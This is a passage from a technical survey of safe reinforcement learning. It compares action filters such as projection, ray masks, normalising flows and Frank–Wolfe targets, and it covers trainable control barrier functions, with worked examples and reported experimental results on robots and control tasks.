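The norm $\|v\|_\infty$, the largest component of $v$ in absolute value, is the gauge function of the cube. A point halfway from the centre of the cube to its surface therefore maps to the point halfway from $c$ to the boundary of the safe set, in the same direction. Tabas and Zhang prove that the map is one-to-one and reaches every safe action. They take $c$ from a linear controller that they design together with the set of safe states.

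The *ray mask* of Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, follows the same idea but starts from the set of actions the actuators can deliver:

$$\bar a = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda_{\text{feas}}}\,(a-c).$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the safe set, and $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{feas}}$ are the distances from $c$ to the boundaries of the safe and feasible sets in the direction of $a$.

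For the car at distance 2 and speed 1.5, the safe accelerations run from $-1$ to 0.14, with their centre at $-0.43$, and the feasible ones run from $-1$ to 1. The mapping changes full throttle to 0.14, as projection does. But it also changes a raw action of 0.10, which is already safe, to $-0.22$, so the car brakes when the policy proposes mild acceleration.

### Why no direction disappears

Walter and colleagues prove that the Jacobian of any ray mask has full rank wherever the map is differentiable, except in a tiny region around the centre $c$. Each action can be described by its distance from $c$ and the angles of its direction. The mask does not change the angles, and the executed distance increases strictly with the raw distance. In these coordinates the Jacobian is triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so it is invertible.

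To compare this with projection, take the half-space $0.6\,a_1+0.8\,a_2\le1$, limit both components to between $-2$ and 2, and measure from the safe action $(0,0)$. The raw action $(2,1)$ now becomes $(1,0.5)$, and the Jacobian there is

$$M = \begin{bmatrix}0.7 & -0.4\\ 0.1 & 0.3\end{bmatrix}.$$

When the best action was $(0.8,-0.6)$, projection gave a gradient of zero and left the policy stuck at $(2,1)$. With the ray mask, the critic's gradient at $(1,0.5)$ is $(-0.2,-1.1)$. Multiplying it by $M^\top$ gives $(-0.25,-0.25)$, which moves the raw action inwards.

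No two feasible raw actions map to the same executed action, so a critic that takes raw actions as input has no plateau either. The benefit therefore holds whether the filter counts as part of the policy or the environment. For PPO, Stolz and colleagues show that the two treatments give the same gradient, since the mask doesn't depend on the policy's parameters.

The gradient can still vanish in the step just before the map. Tabas and Zhang keep the network's output inside the cube with a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. To execute an action on the safe boundary, the policy has to push the output towards the flat end of this function. At an output of 0.99, the slope is only 0.02. A policy that samples from a normal distribution avoids the flat end, but its samples can land outside the feasible set, and if the software clips those samples, it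 reintroduces aliasing.

In a 2021 simulation of a grid with three generators and three controllable power sources, Tabas and Zhang trained their policy with DDPG for 200 episodes. The policy outperformed the linear controller and kept a generator angle within its limit of 0.1 radians throughout training. A policy trained with a penalty on violations exceeded the limit early in training and again in tests. Tabas and Zhang did not compare the gauge map with projection.

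### What the rescaling costs

These maps change safe actions as well as unsafe ones, and they weaken the gradient. Walter and colleagues illustrate this with a safe ball and a feasible ball that share a centre. In this case, the ray mask scales actions about the centre by the ratio of the safe radius to the feasible radius. In ordinary coordinates, this multiplies both the radial and tangential parts of the gradient by the same ratio. If the safe ball has a fifth of the feasible ball's radius, the policy receives a fifth of the gradient, and its exploration noise shrinks as well.

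Walter and colleagues therefore proposed a *hyperbolic ray mask*, which changes safe actions less. If the raw action lies at distance $\lambda_a$ from the centre, the executed one lies at distance

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}\,\frac{\tanh(\lambda_a/\lambda_{\text{safe}})}{\tanh(\lambda_{\text{feas}}/\lambda_{\text{safe}})}.$$

The table shows the executed distance for a safe radius of 1 and a feasible radius of 5, with the slope of the map in brackets.

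| Raw distance | Projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 (1) | 0.10 (0.2) | 0.46 (0.79) |
| 1.5 | 1.00 (0) | 0.30 (0.2) | 0.91 (0.18) |
| 4.0 | 1.00 (0) | 0.80 (0.2) | 1.00 (0.001) |

The hyperbolic mask passes back a useful gradient for actions close to the safe set. Its Jacobian still has full rank far outside the set, but a slope of 0.001 there is hardly more useful than a slope of zero.

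Because the linear mask rescales nearly every action, a penalty on the distance between raw and executed actions constantly pulls the policy towards the centre of the safe set, even when the raw actions are already safe. Engineers also cannot judge the policy by removing the mask, because the raw actions produce the learned behaviour only when the mask rescales them.

Stolz and colleagues (2024) trained PPO with the ray mask on four tasks, with ten runs each. They compared it with unfiltered PPO and with a filter that replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones. On a task where a point had to get around an obstacle, the return was $-20$ with the ray mask, $-60$ with random replacement and $-71$ without a filter. On a simulated walking robot with limited motor power, the return was 1,942 with the ray mask and 235 with random replacement. On the two quadrotor tasks, the ray mask and random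 replacement did about equally well. None of these comparisons includes projection, so they don't show how much keeping the gradient helped.

They also tested a *generator mask* for zonotopes, in which the policy outputs the weights on the zonotope's generating vectors. Computing the action from these weights takes only a matrix multiplication. If there are more vectors than action components, many sets of weights produce the same action, but no direction of the executed action is lost. The generator mask had the best return on the obstacle task, 19. On the walking robot, its return was 1,444, lower than the ray mask's, probably because the policy had to choose 36 weights to control six joints.

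### Learning the map from examples

A designer can also train a network to produce safe actions. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, used a *normalising flow*, a network built from invertible layers. Each layer splits its input $z$ into two parts, copies the first and rescales the second:

$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = \big(z_2 - t(z_1,s)\big)\odot \exp\big(-k(z_1,s)\big).$$

The functions $t$ and $k$ are small neural networks that also receive the state, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The layer's Jacobian is triangular, with ones and exponentials on the diagonal. Exponentials are never zero, so each layer's Jacobian has full rank, and so does the product of the Jacobians of all layers.

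The flow learns from samples of safe actions before reinforcement learning begins, and then stays fixed. The samples can come from a non-convex set, which projection and the ray mask handle poorly. But the flow only approximates the safe set. With random inputs, Brahmanage and colleagues found that 99.98 per cent of its outputs were valid for a two-jointed arm whose torques had to stay in a disc, but only 86 per cent for the bike-sharing task. A projection corrects any invalid action before execution, so the safety guarantee still comes from projection.

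The flow also fails to reach some safe actions. On HalfCheetah it covered 78 per cent of them, so it may miss the best one. Even so, the method matched the returns of Lin and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe method on three simulated robots and exceeded them on the arm and the bikes. It also trained two to three times faster, not counting the time spent preparing the flow. DDPG with plain projection trained faster still but had lower returns.

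### Choosing a target inside the safe set

The Frank–Wolfe method of Lin and colleagues keeps the projection but never differentiates it. For each state, it projects the raw action to get $\bar a$ and finds the safe action $c$ that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's slope. It then sets a target between the two and trains the policy to output that target:

$$c = \arg\max_{u\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)} u^\top\nabla_{\bar a}Q(s,\bar a), \qquad \tilde a = \bar a + \alpha\,(c-\bar a), \qquad \text{loss} = \|\mu_\theta(s)-\tilde a\|^2.$$

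In the half-space trap, the raw action $(2,1)$ projects to $(1.4,0.2)$, where the critic's slope is $(-0.6,-0.8)$. If both action components must lie between $-2$ and 2, the furthest safe action in that direction is $(-2,-2)$. For $\alpha=0.1$ the target is $(1.06,-0.02)$, well inside the safe set, and the policy moves towards it.

The Frank–Wolfe gap, $(c-\bar a)^\top\nabla_{\bar a}Q$, distinguishes a trap from a real optimum. It is 3.8 in this example. If the best action were instead at $(2,1)$, outside the safe set, the gradient at $(1.4,0.2)$ would point straight out of the set, and the gap would be zero because no safe action lies further in that direction.

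Lin and colleagues prove convergence for a version that stores a separate action for each of finitely many states. They assume exact critics, convex safe sets, and rewards and transition probabilities that vary smoothly with the action. If the step size is proportional to the gap, no update makes the policy worse in any state, and the smallest gap over $T$ updates shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The proof doesn't cover neural networks or a fixed $\alpha$. With a fixed $\alpha$, the target may keep moving along a flat boundary after the gap reaches zero, because all points on it tie for the maximum.

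In their 2021 experiments, the neural version had the highest return on every task. On a communication network where an agent divided three data flows among nine paths, it scored 13,771. DDPG with projection scored 1,514, and adding a penalty on corrections raised that to 9,010. The policy also learned the constraint, because the targets are always safe. On HalfCheetah, its raw actions violated the power limit in 3 per cent of steps, compared with over 75 per cent for PPO, TRPO and SAC with projection. However, in the later benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues, a projection layer did better on HalfCheetah. The method is also slow, since every policy update needs a projection and a second optimisation for each state in the batch.

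### Passing the gradient through unchanged

One can also replace the ray mask's Jacobian with the identity matrix, although the same substitution worked badly for the filter in Cinun and Hu's experiments. Walter and colleagues call this a *pass-through gradient*. It removes the shrinkage and saves computation, and they argue that it leads to the right action if the action with the highest return is safe.

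If that action is unsafe, the policy converges to the point where the line from the centre to that action crosses the boundary, which is generally not the best safe action. In the half-space example, where the best action is $(2,1)$, the policy converges to $(1,0.5)$, with a return of $-0.625$, while the best safe action is $(1.4,0.2)$, with a return of $-0.5$. The critic's slope at $(1,0.5)$ is also $(1,0.5)$, which points along the ray, so the pass-through gradient pushes the raw action outwards without changing its direction. The true Jacobian turns this slope into $(0.75,-0.25)$. The first component of the raw action is already at its limit, but the second can fall, and at $(2,0.29)$ the mask produces $(1.4,0.2)$.

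### Correcting actions with a learned critic

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes the *Unrolling Safety Layer* for cases where no safe set is available. A second critic $Q_c$ learns the expected discounted number of future violations, which must stay below a limit $\delta$. The policy minimises

$$-Q(s,a) + \kappa\max\big(0,\ Q_c(s,a)-\delta\big),$$

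so it receives a gradient towards safety even when its raw action is unsafe. Before execution, the layer makes up to 20 small gradient steps that reduce $Q_c$, and stops correcting once the estimate is below the limit.

Both the final correction and the penalty in the policy's loss reduced violations in a 2023 test, in which a four-legged robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. With the full method, the robot exceeded the limit in 0.6 per cent of steps, compared with 5 per cent without the correction and 39 per cent without the penalty. With Dalal and colleagues' linear safety layer, it did so in 13 per cent. On a navigation task, the new method was safer than that layer but earned less than half its return, 6.4 against 13.6.

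The learned critic makes errors, so violations remained on most tasks and the method gives no hard guarantee. The extra steps also made choosing an action five times slower than with plain TD3, but at 2.5 milliseconds it was still fast enough for many robots.

### Drawing again until the action is safe

A stochastic policy can discard unsafe actions and resample instead of correcting them. The executed actions then follow the policy's distribution truncated to the safe set. This method only requires checking whether an action is safe, so the safe set can have any shape.

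Computing the policy gradient for this distribution is harder. By the rules of the logarithm,

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{safe}}(\bar a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar a\mid s) - \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{safe}\mid s).$$

Stolz and colleagues tested a mask with this distribution but left out the last term because they couldn't compute its gradient for zonotopes. This omission biases the estimate. For a policy with mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.5 and a limit of 1, the remaining score averages $-3.05$ instead of zero. Their sampling method also took about 170 times the computation of plain PPO on the six-jointed walking robot, so they abandoned the test there.

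*Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) avoids the missing term by changing the decision process. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, the state stays the same, the task reward is zero and a second reward gives a penalty of $-K$. The algorithm, a version of SAC, can then learn from all raw proposals. It trains for many penalty weights at once, so the designer doesn't have to pick one in advance.

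The penalty is needed because rejection sampling can be very slow. In the example above, 16 per cent of draws are safe, so the policy needs about six attempts per action. If the mean drifts to 3, the policy needs about 30,000 attempts. Hung and colleagues report that the penalty leads to high acceptance rates, and that their method solves two to five orders of magnitude fewer quadratic programs than most competing methods. It also learned faster and chose actions more quickly than those methods.

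This only partly solves the gradient problem, for two reasons. All unsafe proposals in a state have the same consequences, so an exact critic is flat over the entire unsafe region, rather than only along the normals as with projection. The policy has to learn from sampled actions inside the safe set and from the drop in the critic's value at its edge. The method also assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If the car loses a point for every step until it parks, it earns a task reward of zero by proposing unsafe actions forever, which is more than it gets by driving to the charger, unless the penalty is large enough.

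The table compares the methods.

| Method | Gradient the policy receives | Changes safe actions? | Main computation | Requirements for the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Loses normal directions | No | One quadratic program per action | Convex |
| Gauge map | Full rank | Yes | Closed formula | Polytope with a known interior action |
| Linear ray mask | Full rank, but weaker | Yes | One linear program, plus finding the centre | Convex, with a computable centre |
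| Hyperbolic ray mask | Full rank, but tiny far outside | Yes, but less | Same as linear ray mask | Same as linear ray mask |
| Normalising flow | Full rank | Yes | Network evaluation, with projection as a fallback | Samples of safe actions; any shape |
| Frank–Wolfe | Doesn't use the filter's Jacobian | No | Projection and a second optimisation in every update | Convex |
| Pass-through ray mask | Undiminished, but sometimes wrong | Yes | Same as linear ray mask | Same as linear ray mask |
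| Unrolling Safety Layer | Comes from a penalty in the loss | Only if the critic misjudges them | Up to 20 gradient steps per action | None, but no hard guarantee |
| Acceptance–rejection | Comes from raw proposals and a penalty | No | Repeated draws and safety checks | Any shape that software can check |

### Projection and ray masks with three algorithms

In 2025, Walter and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of projection with the ray mask. They used SHAC, which differentiates through a simulator for a limited number of steps and relies on a critic for the rest. SHAC's gradient must pass through the filter at every step, so losing a direction of it matters more than it does for PPO and SAC, which treated the filter as part of the environment.

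The experiments used pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks similar to those of Markgraf and colleagues. Each combination had ten runs, with settings tuned for training without a filter. The averages exclude runs that got stuck, so they overstate the performance of any method that had stuck runs.

| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Projection | Linear ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 (1 stuck) | −8 (2 stuck) | −8 |
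| | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Energy | SHAC | −114,164 (1 stuck) | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| | PPO | −2,739 (2 stuck) | −2,293 (3 stuck) | −339,006 |

SHAC's quadrotor results fit the theory. The best action in this task is usually safe, so losing the normal part of the gradient does more harm than weakening it. However, the confidence intervals for projection and the ray mask overlap, and the ray mask took longer to converge, at about 67,000 steps compared with 46,000 for projection and 20,000 without a filter.

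The other results depend on more than the Jacobian's rank. On the energy task, the ray mask improved SHAC's return tenfold but made PPO's much worse. Walter and colleagues suggest that weaker gradients stabilised SHAC on this noisy task, and that slower learning along the rays held PPO back. They use the same property to explain a success and a failure, and the experiments don't test either explanation separately. SAC did poorly on the pendulum for a different reason, because its critic diverged after early returns close to the best.

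They also tested modifications with SHAC. Regularisation means adding a loss on the squared correction, as in the previous section.

| Filter for SHAC | Stuck on pendulum | Stuck on quadrotor | Stuck on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection, regularised | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask, regularised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask, pass-through | 2 | 1 | 2 |
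| Hyperbolic ray mask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask, regularised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a simple regularisation penalty, projection performed about as well as unfiltered training. For the linear ray mask, the penalty only sped up learning on the quadrotor. The pass-through gradient matched unfiltered training on the quadrotor but caused the most stuck runs, including two on the energy task, where some of the best actions are unsafe. The hyperbolic mask led to clearly worse policies than projection on the two balancing tasks without regularisation, but achieved the best quadrotor result of all the filters with it.

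The ray mask also depends on how the software finds the centre of the safe set. Walter and colleagues compared fitting a zonotope inside the set with a midpoint method that needs less computation. It projects the raw action onto the safe set, continues in a straight line to the far side, and takes the midpoint. The midpoint method leaves safe actions unchanged, but with it SHAC's return fell from $-251$ to $-432$ on the quadrotor and from $-8,793$ to $-79,594$ on the energy task. They conclude that a smooth map matters more than rare interventions. The midpoint method makes the map jump at the edge of the safe set. If the safe actions run from $-1$ to 1 and the feasible ones from $-5$ to 5, a raw action of 1 stays at 1, but the linear formula turns 1.01 into about 0.2.

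On the pendulum, the ray mask made training 7.5 to 9.9 times slower than without a filter, roughly twice the slowdown from projection. Most of the extra time goes into finding the centre of a safe action set that the software must first derive from the safe states. If the designer specifies the safe action set directly as a zonotope, its centre is known, and the ray mask needs only a linear program, while projection needs a quadratic one.

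## What changes when the filter is trained together with the policy?

The methods so far change the policy, its update rule or the mapping. Training can also adjust the safety constraints. A CBF filter has four parts that a designer can make trainable: the rate $\alpha$ at which the system may approach the boundary, the weights of the quadratic program (QP), the estimated model error, and the barrier function $h$ itself. Some of these receive the part of the gradient that projection prevents from reaching the policy, but that same gradient can weaken the filter.

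### The gradient with respect to the rate

Take a single active constraint with a linear rate, $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$. The filter's closed form is then

$$\bar a = a - \frac{L_f h + L_g h\,a + \alpha h}{\|L_g h\|^2}\,(L_g h)^\top.$$

Only the term $\alpha h$ contains the rate, so

$$\frac{\partial \bar a}{\partial \alpha} = -\frac{h\,(L_g h)^\top}{\|L_g h\|^2}.$$

This vector lies in the normal direction, in which the policy can no longer move the executed action. Changing the raw action can move the executed action only along the boundary of the safe action set, but changing $\alpha$ moves the boundary and the executed action with it.

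In the wall example, the point is at 0.5, the wall is at 1, and the filter limits the speed to $\alpha(1-x) = 0.5\,\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter reduces a raw speed of 2 to 0.5. The executed speed then has slope 0 in the raw speed and slope 0.5 in $\alpha$, so training on a reward for speed raises $\alpha$, which loosens the filter. This continues until $\alpha$ reaches 4, where the limit equals the raw speed. Beyond that, the constraint is inactive and only the policy receives a gradient.

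The gradient can also tighten the filter. In the half-space trap, the raw action $(2,1)$ projects to $(1.4,0.2)$, while the best action, $(0.8,-0.6)$, lies inside the safe set. The constraint is $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 \le \alpha h$, with $h = 1$ and $\alpha$ initially 1. The executed action's derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the critic's slope is $(-0.6,-0.8)$, so the gradient for $\alpha$ is their dot product, $-1$. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the executed action moves in a straight line to the best one.

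A trainable rate can therefore escape a trap that stops the policy. But the raw action stays at $(2,1)$, so the policy now relies on the filter to complete the task as well as to stay safe. If several states share the rate, the filter also becomes too strict in the other states.

With several constraints, implicit differentiation can provide these derivatives. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) merges the constraints into one smooth barrier, so the filter again has a closed-form solution and doesn't need a QP solver.

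### Which changes keep the guarantee

In continuous time, any positive $\alpha$ keeps the point from crossing the wall, because the permitted speed falls to zero there. A digital controller that holds each action for a time $T$ also needs an upper limit on $\alpha$. If the point moves at the permitted speed, each step multiplies its distance from the wall by $1-\alpha T$, so it crosses the wall if $\alpha T > 1$. With $T = 0.5$, $\alpha$ must not exceed 2, but the reward for speed would push it to 4. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) tunes such rates by Q-learning and keeps each between 0 and 1 at every update, so its barrier functions stay valid throughout learning.

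Training the barrier function is riskier than training $\alpha$. Suppose training can shift the barrier function by an offset $b$, so that $h = 1 + b - x$. The executed speed becomes $\alpha(1+b-x)$, which has slope $\alpha$ in $b$, so training on a reward for speed raises $b$ as well as $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ is harmless, but an offset of 0.2 lets the point travel past the wall towards 1.2, and the reward gradient contains no information about this difference.

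The model-error term has the same weakness. If the filter estimates a drift of 0.1 towards the wall, it lowers the speed limit from 0.5 to 0.4. The executed speed has slope $-1$ in the estimated drift, so training on a reward for speed would lower the estimate whatever the real drift is. The designer should therefore fit this term to measured motion and block the reward gradient from updating it.

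Training the weights of the QP is safer because it leaves the constraints unchanged. In the earlier example with two motors, plain projection turned the raw action $(1,0)$ into $(0,0)$. If the QP instead minimises $(u-a)^\top W(u-a)$, where $W$ is the matrix in the return, it gives the best safe action, $(0,0.8)$.

| Trained part | What it changes | When the guarantee survives |
|---|---|---|
| Rate $\alpha$ | How fast the system may approach the boundary | The rate stays positive and suits the time step, the barrier is valid, and the QP always has a solution |
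| QP weights | Which safe action replaces an unsafe one | The weight matrix stays positive definite, and the constraints already guarantee safety |
| Model error | How much margin the constraint includes | The true error stays within the estimated bounds |
| Barrier function | Which states count as safe | A separate check shows that the new barrier is valid |

### BarrierNet

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, made the rates depend on what the robot observes. An ordinary network reads the observations $z$ and passes its outputs to a final layer that solves

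$$\min_u\ \tfrac12 u^\top H(z)\,u + F(z)^\top u$$

subject to the CBF constraints and the actuator limits. If $H$ is the identity matrix, this is a projection of the raw action $-F$. The network also outputs a positive rate for each stage of a higher-order barrier. For the car that brakes before a wall, with distance $d$ and speed $v$, two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ give

$$u \le p_1 p_2\,d - (p_1+p_2)\,v.$$

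With both rates equal to 1, this is the constraint $u \le d - 2v$ from the earlier section on filters.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the system safe if the rates are Lipschitz continuous. The proof works backwards through the stages. The last condition keeps the previous stage's function non-negative, and the same argument repeats back to the original constraint. The proof assumes a known model, a suitable starting state and a QP that always has a solution.

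Positive rates don't ensure the last condition. With rates of 1, the QP had no solution at distance 2 and speed 1.9, because the brakes can't bring acceleration below $-1$. Raising $p_2$ to 10 relaxes the upper limit on acceleration to $-0.9$, so the QP has a solution again. But even under full braking, this limit drops below $-1$ after little more than 0.01 time units, and the QP again has no solution.

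Changing the rate $p_1$ can violate the first-stage condition $p_1 d - v \ge 0$ even if the car hasn't moved. At distance $d = 2$ and speed $v = 1.5$, lowering $p_1$ from 1 to 0.7 reduces $p_1 d - v$ from 0.5 to $-0.1$. The exact constraint includes the rate of change of $p_1$ to prevent this, but Xiao and colleagues set that term to zero in their navigation experiments, on the grounds that they solve the QP in discrete time.

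The 2021 experiments used imitation, not reinforcement learning. In the first, a vehicle had to merge into traffic and stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The training examples came either from an optimal controller, whose path ran along the safety boundary, or from a more cautious one. All ten BarrierNets trained on the cautious examples kept the required gap, but with the optimal examples the gap sometimes fell slightly below the limit because the layer acted only at discrete times. Ordinary networks could violate the limit in both cases. BarrierNet took less than 0.01 seconds to compute an action, compared with 30 seconds for the optimal controller.

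In the second experiment, a wheeled robot learned from 100 example trajectories to pass a round obstacle. BarrierNet followed the examples closely, while a network behind a CBF filter with fixed rates kept much further from the obstacle. When Xiao and colleagues enlarged the obstacle after training, both filtered networks avoided it and the ordinary network collided. BarrierNet also avoided an obstacle in a three-dimensional task, though its actions matched the examples less closely.

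These results show that training a filter's rates can make it less cautious. They don't show how training on a reward would change the rates, because the loss was the distance to a demonstrated action and the demonstrations were already safe. The experiments also kept the ordinary squared distance in the QP, so they didn't test trained weights.

### Learning the model's error

For a filter inside reinforcement learning, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, started from a poor model and learned its error with a Gaussian process. This method estimates an unknown function from data and also gives the uncertainty $\sigma(s)$ of its estimate $\mu(s)$. For a barrier with a flat boundary and normal $n$, the constraint is

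$$h\big(f(s)+g(s)u+\mu(s)\big) - k\,|n|^\top\sigma(s) \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s) - \varepsilon.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ give the next state under the rough model, $k$ sets the confidence level, and $\eta$ limits how much $h$ may shrink in one step. The slack $\varepsilon$ carries a very large penalty.

In the wall example, data loosens the filter in the same way. If the estimated drift is 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.05, the filter allows for a drift of 0.15 and limits the speed to 0.35. When more data reduces the uncertainty to 0.01, the limit rises to 0.39, regardless of the reward.

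Cheng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with probability $1-\delta$ if the QP never needs slack. For this to hold over a whole run, the true error must stay inside the confidence band in every state the system visits, a stricter condition than 95 per cent confidence in each state separately. If the QP does need slack, $h$ can fall as low as $-\varepsilon/\eta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the system can go 0.1 past the boundary, ten times the slack in any single step.

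The filter's past corrections also guided the policy. After each round of training, the controller added the earlier corrections to its next proposals, so learning continued from the actions the machine had executed. Storing every earlier policy and filter would take too much computation, so a second network learned the sum of the corrections. The filter still checked the final action, so errors in this network didn't affect safety.

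In the 2019 pendulum test, the mass and length in the model were both 40 per cent too high. TRPO and DDPG left the safe range of angles during training only without the filter, and they learned much faster with it. By the last round, the filter no longer intervened. In the second test, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a lane. Neither filtered agent came closer than 2 metres to another car, while almost all unfiltered runs had collisions. DDPG failed to learn a good policy even with the filter, which shows that safety in this design doesn't depend on successful learning.

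Emam and colleagues extended the approach to barriers with curved boundaries, such as round obstacles, and passed the policy gradient through the filter. They trained one Gaussian process for each state variable, which gives a box of possible errors, and the filter guards against the worst corner of that box. The box has $2^n$ corners for $n$ state variables, so six variables give 64. No violations occurred during training in either the wheeled-robot or the car-following task.

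Emam and colleagues also used the error model to simulate short sequences of filtered actions, which they added to the replay buffer as extra training data. This gave the fastest learning on the robot task. The policy learned from the reward, but the Gaussian processes learned only from measured motion, so the filter could improve during training without reward optimization shrinking its safety margin.

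### Keeping the QP solvable

Constraints that are each reasonable alone can conflict. *Recursive Feasibility Guided Optimal Parameter Adaptation of Differential Convex Optimization Policies* (Parwana and Panagou, 2021) illustrates this with a car between a slow vehicle in front and a faster one behind. At time $t$, the vehicle behind is at position $t$ and the one in front is at $1 + 0.3t$, so the gap between them closes at $t = 1.43$.

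With the same rate $\alpha$ for both barriers, the constraints on the car's speed are

$$1 - \alpha(x-t)\ \le\ u\ \le\ 0.3 + \alpha(1+0.3t-x).$$

A smaller, more cautious $\alpha$ makes the filter fail earlier, because the QP has a solution only while $\alpha(1-0.7t) \ge 0.7$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it has no solution even at the start. With $\alpha = 1$, it fails at time 0.43, and with $\alpha = 5$ at 1.23.

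Their method adjusts the rates by simulating the system over a finite horizon. Backpropagation through the known dynamics gives the gradient of the total reward and of every constraint with respect to the rates $\theta$. If $e_t(\theta) \ge 0$ stands for the constraints at step $t$, a change $d$ in the rates must satisfy

$$e_t(\theta) + \nabla_\theta e_t(\theta)\,d \ge 0 \quad\text{for every step } t.$$

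A linear program picks whichever of these changes most increases the reward to first order. If the QP is already infeasible at some future step, the method finds the constraint there that needs the least relaxation, then changes the rates to relax it while keeping all earlier steps feasible.

In simulation, this kept the middle car's QP feasible for longer. In another test, a wheeled robot had to keep a moving leader within its camera's view and within a range of distances. Adjusting the rates online gave much higher rewards than fixed rates, and the QP stayed feasible. However, the constraint on $d$ is only a linear approximation, so a large update can still make the QP infeasible. Parwana and Panagou left conflicts caused by actuator limits for later tests.

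*Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, replaces the simulated horizon with conditions that a controller can check at each moment. These conditions limit how the rates may change, so that at least one action still satisfies all the constraints. Garg and colleagues note that most heuristic schemes amount to making the rate another variable in the QP. The rate then needs a penalty or bound. Otherwise, in the wall example, the QP could pass a raw speed of 2 at position 0.9 by setting $\alpha = 20$.

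A network that predicts good rates doesn't solve the problem of actuator limits either. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the system may still violate the constraints over the coming steps. Its method instead evaluates candidate rates by their predicted safety and performance, and accounts for the uncertainty of those predictions.

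### Learning the barrier

A designer may have to learn the barrier because the known one is too cautious or none exists. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) starts with a conservative barrier and trains a network to estimate the difference between it and a more permissive one. The intermediate barriers have no safety guarantee, so a separate planning controller protects the system during training. The paper tests the method on a second-order integrator and a ball balanced on a beam.

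*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) tries to keep a four-legged robot from falling without starting from a barrier. A small stumble may lead to a fall many steps later, so the filter uses a safety critic, a network that predicts whether the robot will avoid failure for the next $H$ steps.

The critic learns from recorded motion in which each step is labeled by whether a failure followed within $H$ steps. Failures further away count for less because their cause is less certain. With a discount of 0.95, a failure 20 steps later has a weight of 0.36. Another loss limits how fast the score may fall along safe motion, which gives the predictions the structure of a barrier. A penalty on steep slopes makes the critic smoother.

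Falls become rare as the policy improves, so Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe steps separately and draw 80 per cent of each training batch from the unsafe ones. The filter averages the most pessimistic of five critics' independent predictions and uses the spread $\sigma$ between the critics as a measure of uncertainty.

In the main version, the critic takes the state and the action as input, so the filter needs no model of the robot. The safety score may fall only part of the way towards a threshold of 0.5. If the previous score was 0.9, the next must be at least $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Let $m$ be the amount by which the raw action's score falls short of this, and let $q$ be the slope of the score with respect to the action. The filter executes

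$$\bar a = a + \frac{\max(0,m)}{\|q\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\,q,$$

where $\lambda = 1000$ is the penalty on slack. If the raw action scores 0.6, $m$ is 0.1. For a single motor with $q = 0.5$ and little uncertainty, the correction is $0.1 \times 0.5/0.25 = 0.2$.

This closed form makes the filter fast, but it depends on a linear approximation of the critic, which is less accurate for large corrections. The formula also leaves out actuator limits. With a slope of 0.01 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the same shortfall would require a correction of about 9, more than many actuators could deliver.

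Ju and colleagues train the policy with PPO and add an *anticipation loss*, the squared distance between the policy's mean action and the filtered action. This loss resembles the earlier penalties on corrections, but its gradient also passes through the filter. In a one-dimensional example with a fixed limit of 1 and a policy mean of $\bar m$, the gradient is $2P(a>1)(\bar m-1)$, so the loss pulls the mean to the limit from either side. A policy with its mean at the limit has no margin for noise, whereas a strong enough correction penalty in the reward leaves a margin.

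The safety critic learns only from its own losses, so neither the task reward nor the anticipation loss can make it more lenient. The policy still affects the critic indirectly by determining which states the robot visits.

Ju and colleagues ran all tests in simulation on a model of the Unitree Go2 robot. They trained on flat ground and then tested on flat and uneven ground, with random changes to the actions or sudden pushes. They compared their method with PPO trained under varied conditions, both alone and with a neural CBF filter.

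Unfiltered PPO failed quickly even under infrequent action noise. Both filters raised the success rate substantially, and the new method did best as the noise became more frequent. Pushes degraded all three methods more gradually, but their ranking stayed the same. The new method also kept higher returns, and its advantage was greatest with frequent disturbances on uneven ground.

Earlier warnings may explain part of this result. The table compares the safety critic with SafeFall, an existing fall-prediction method, when the robot was pushed.

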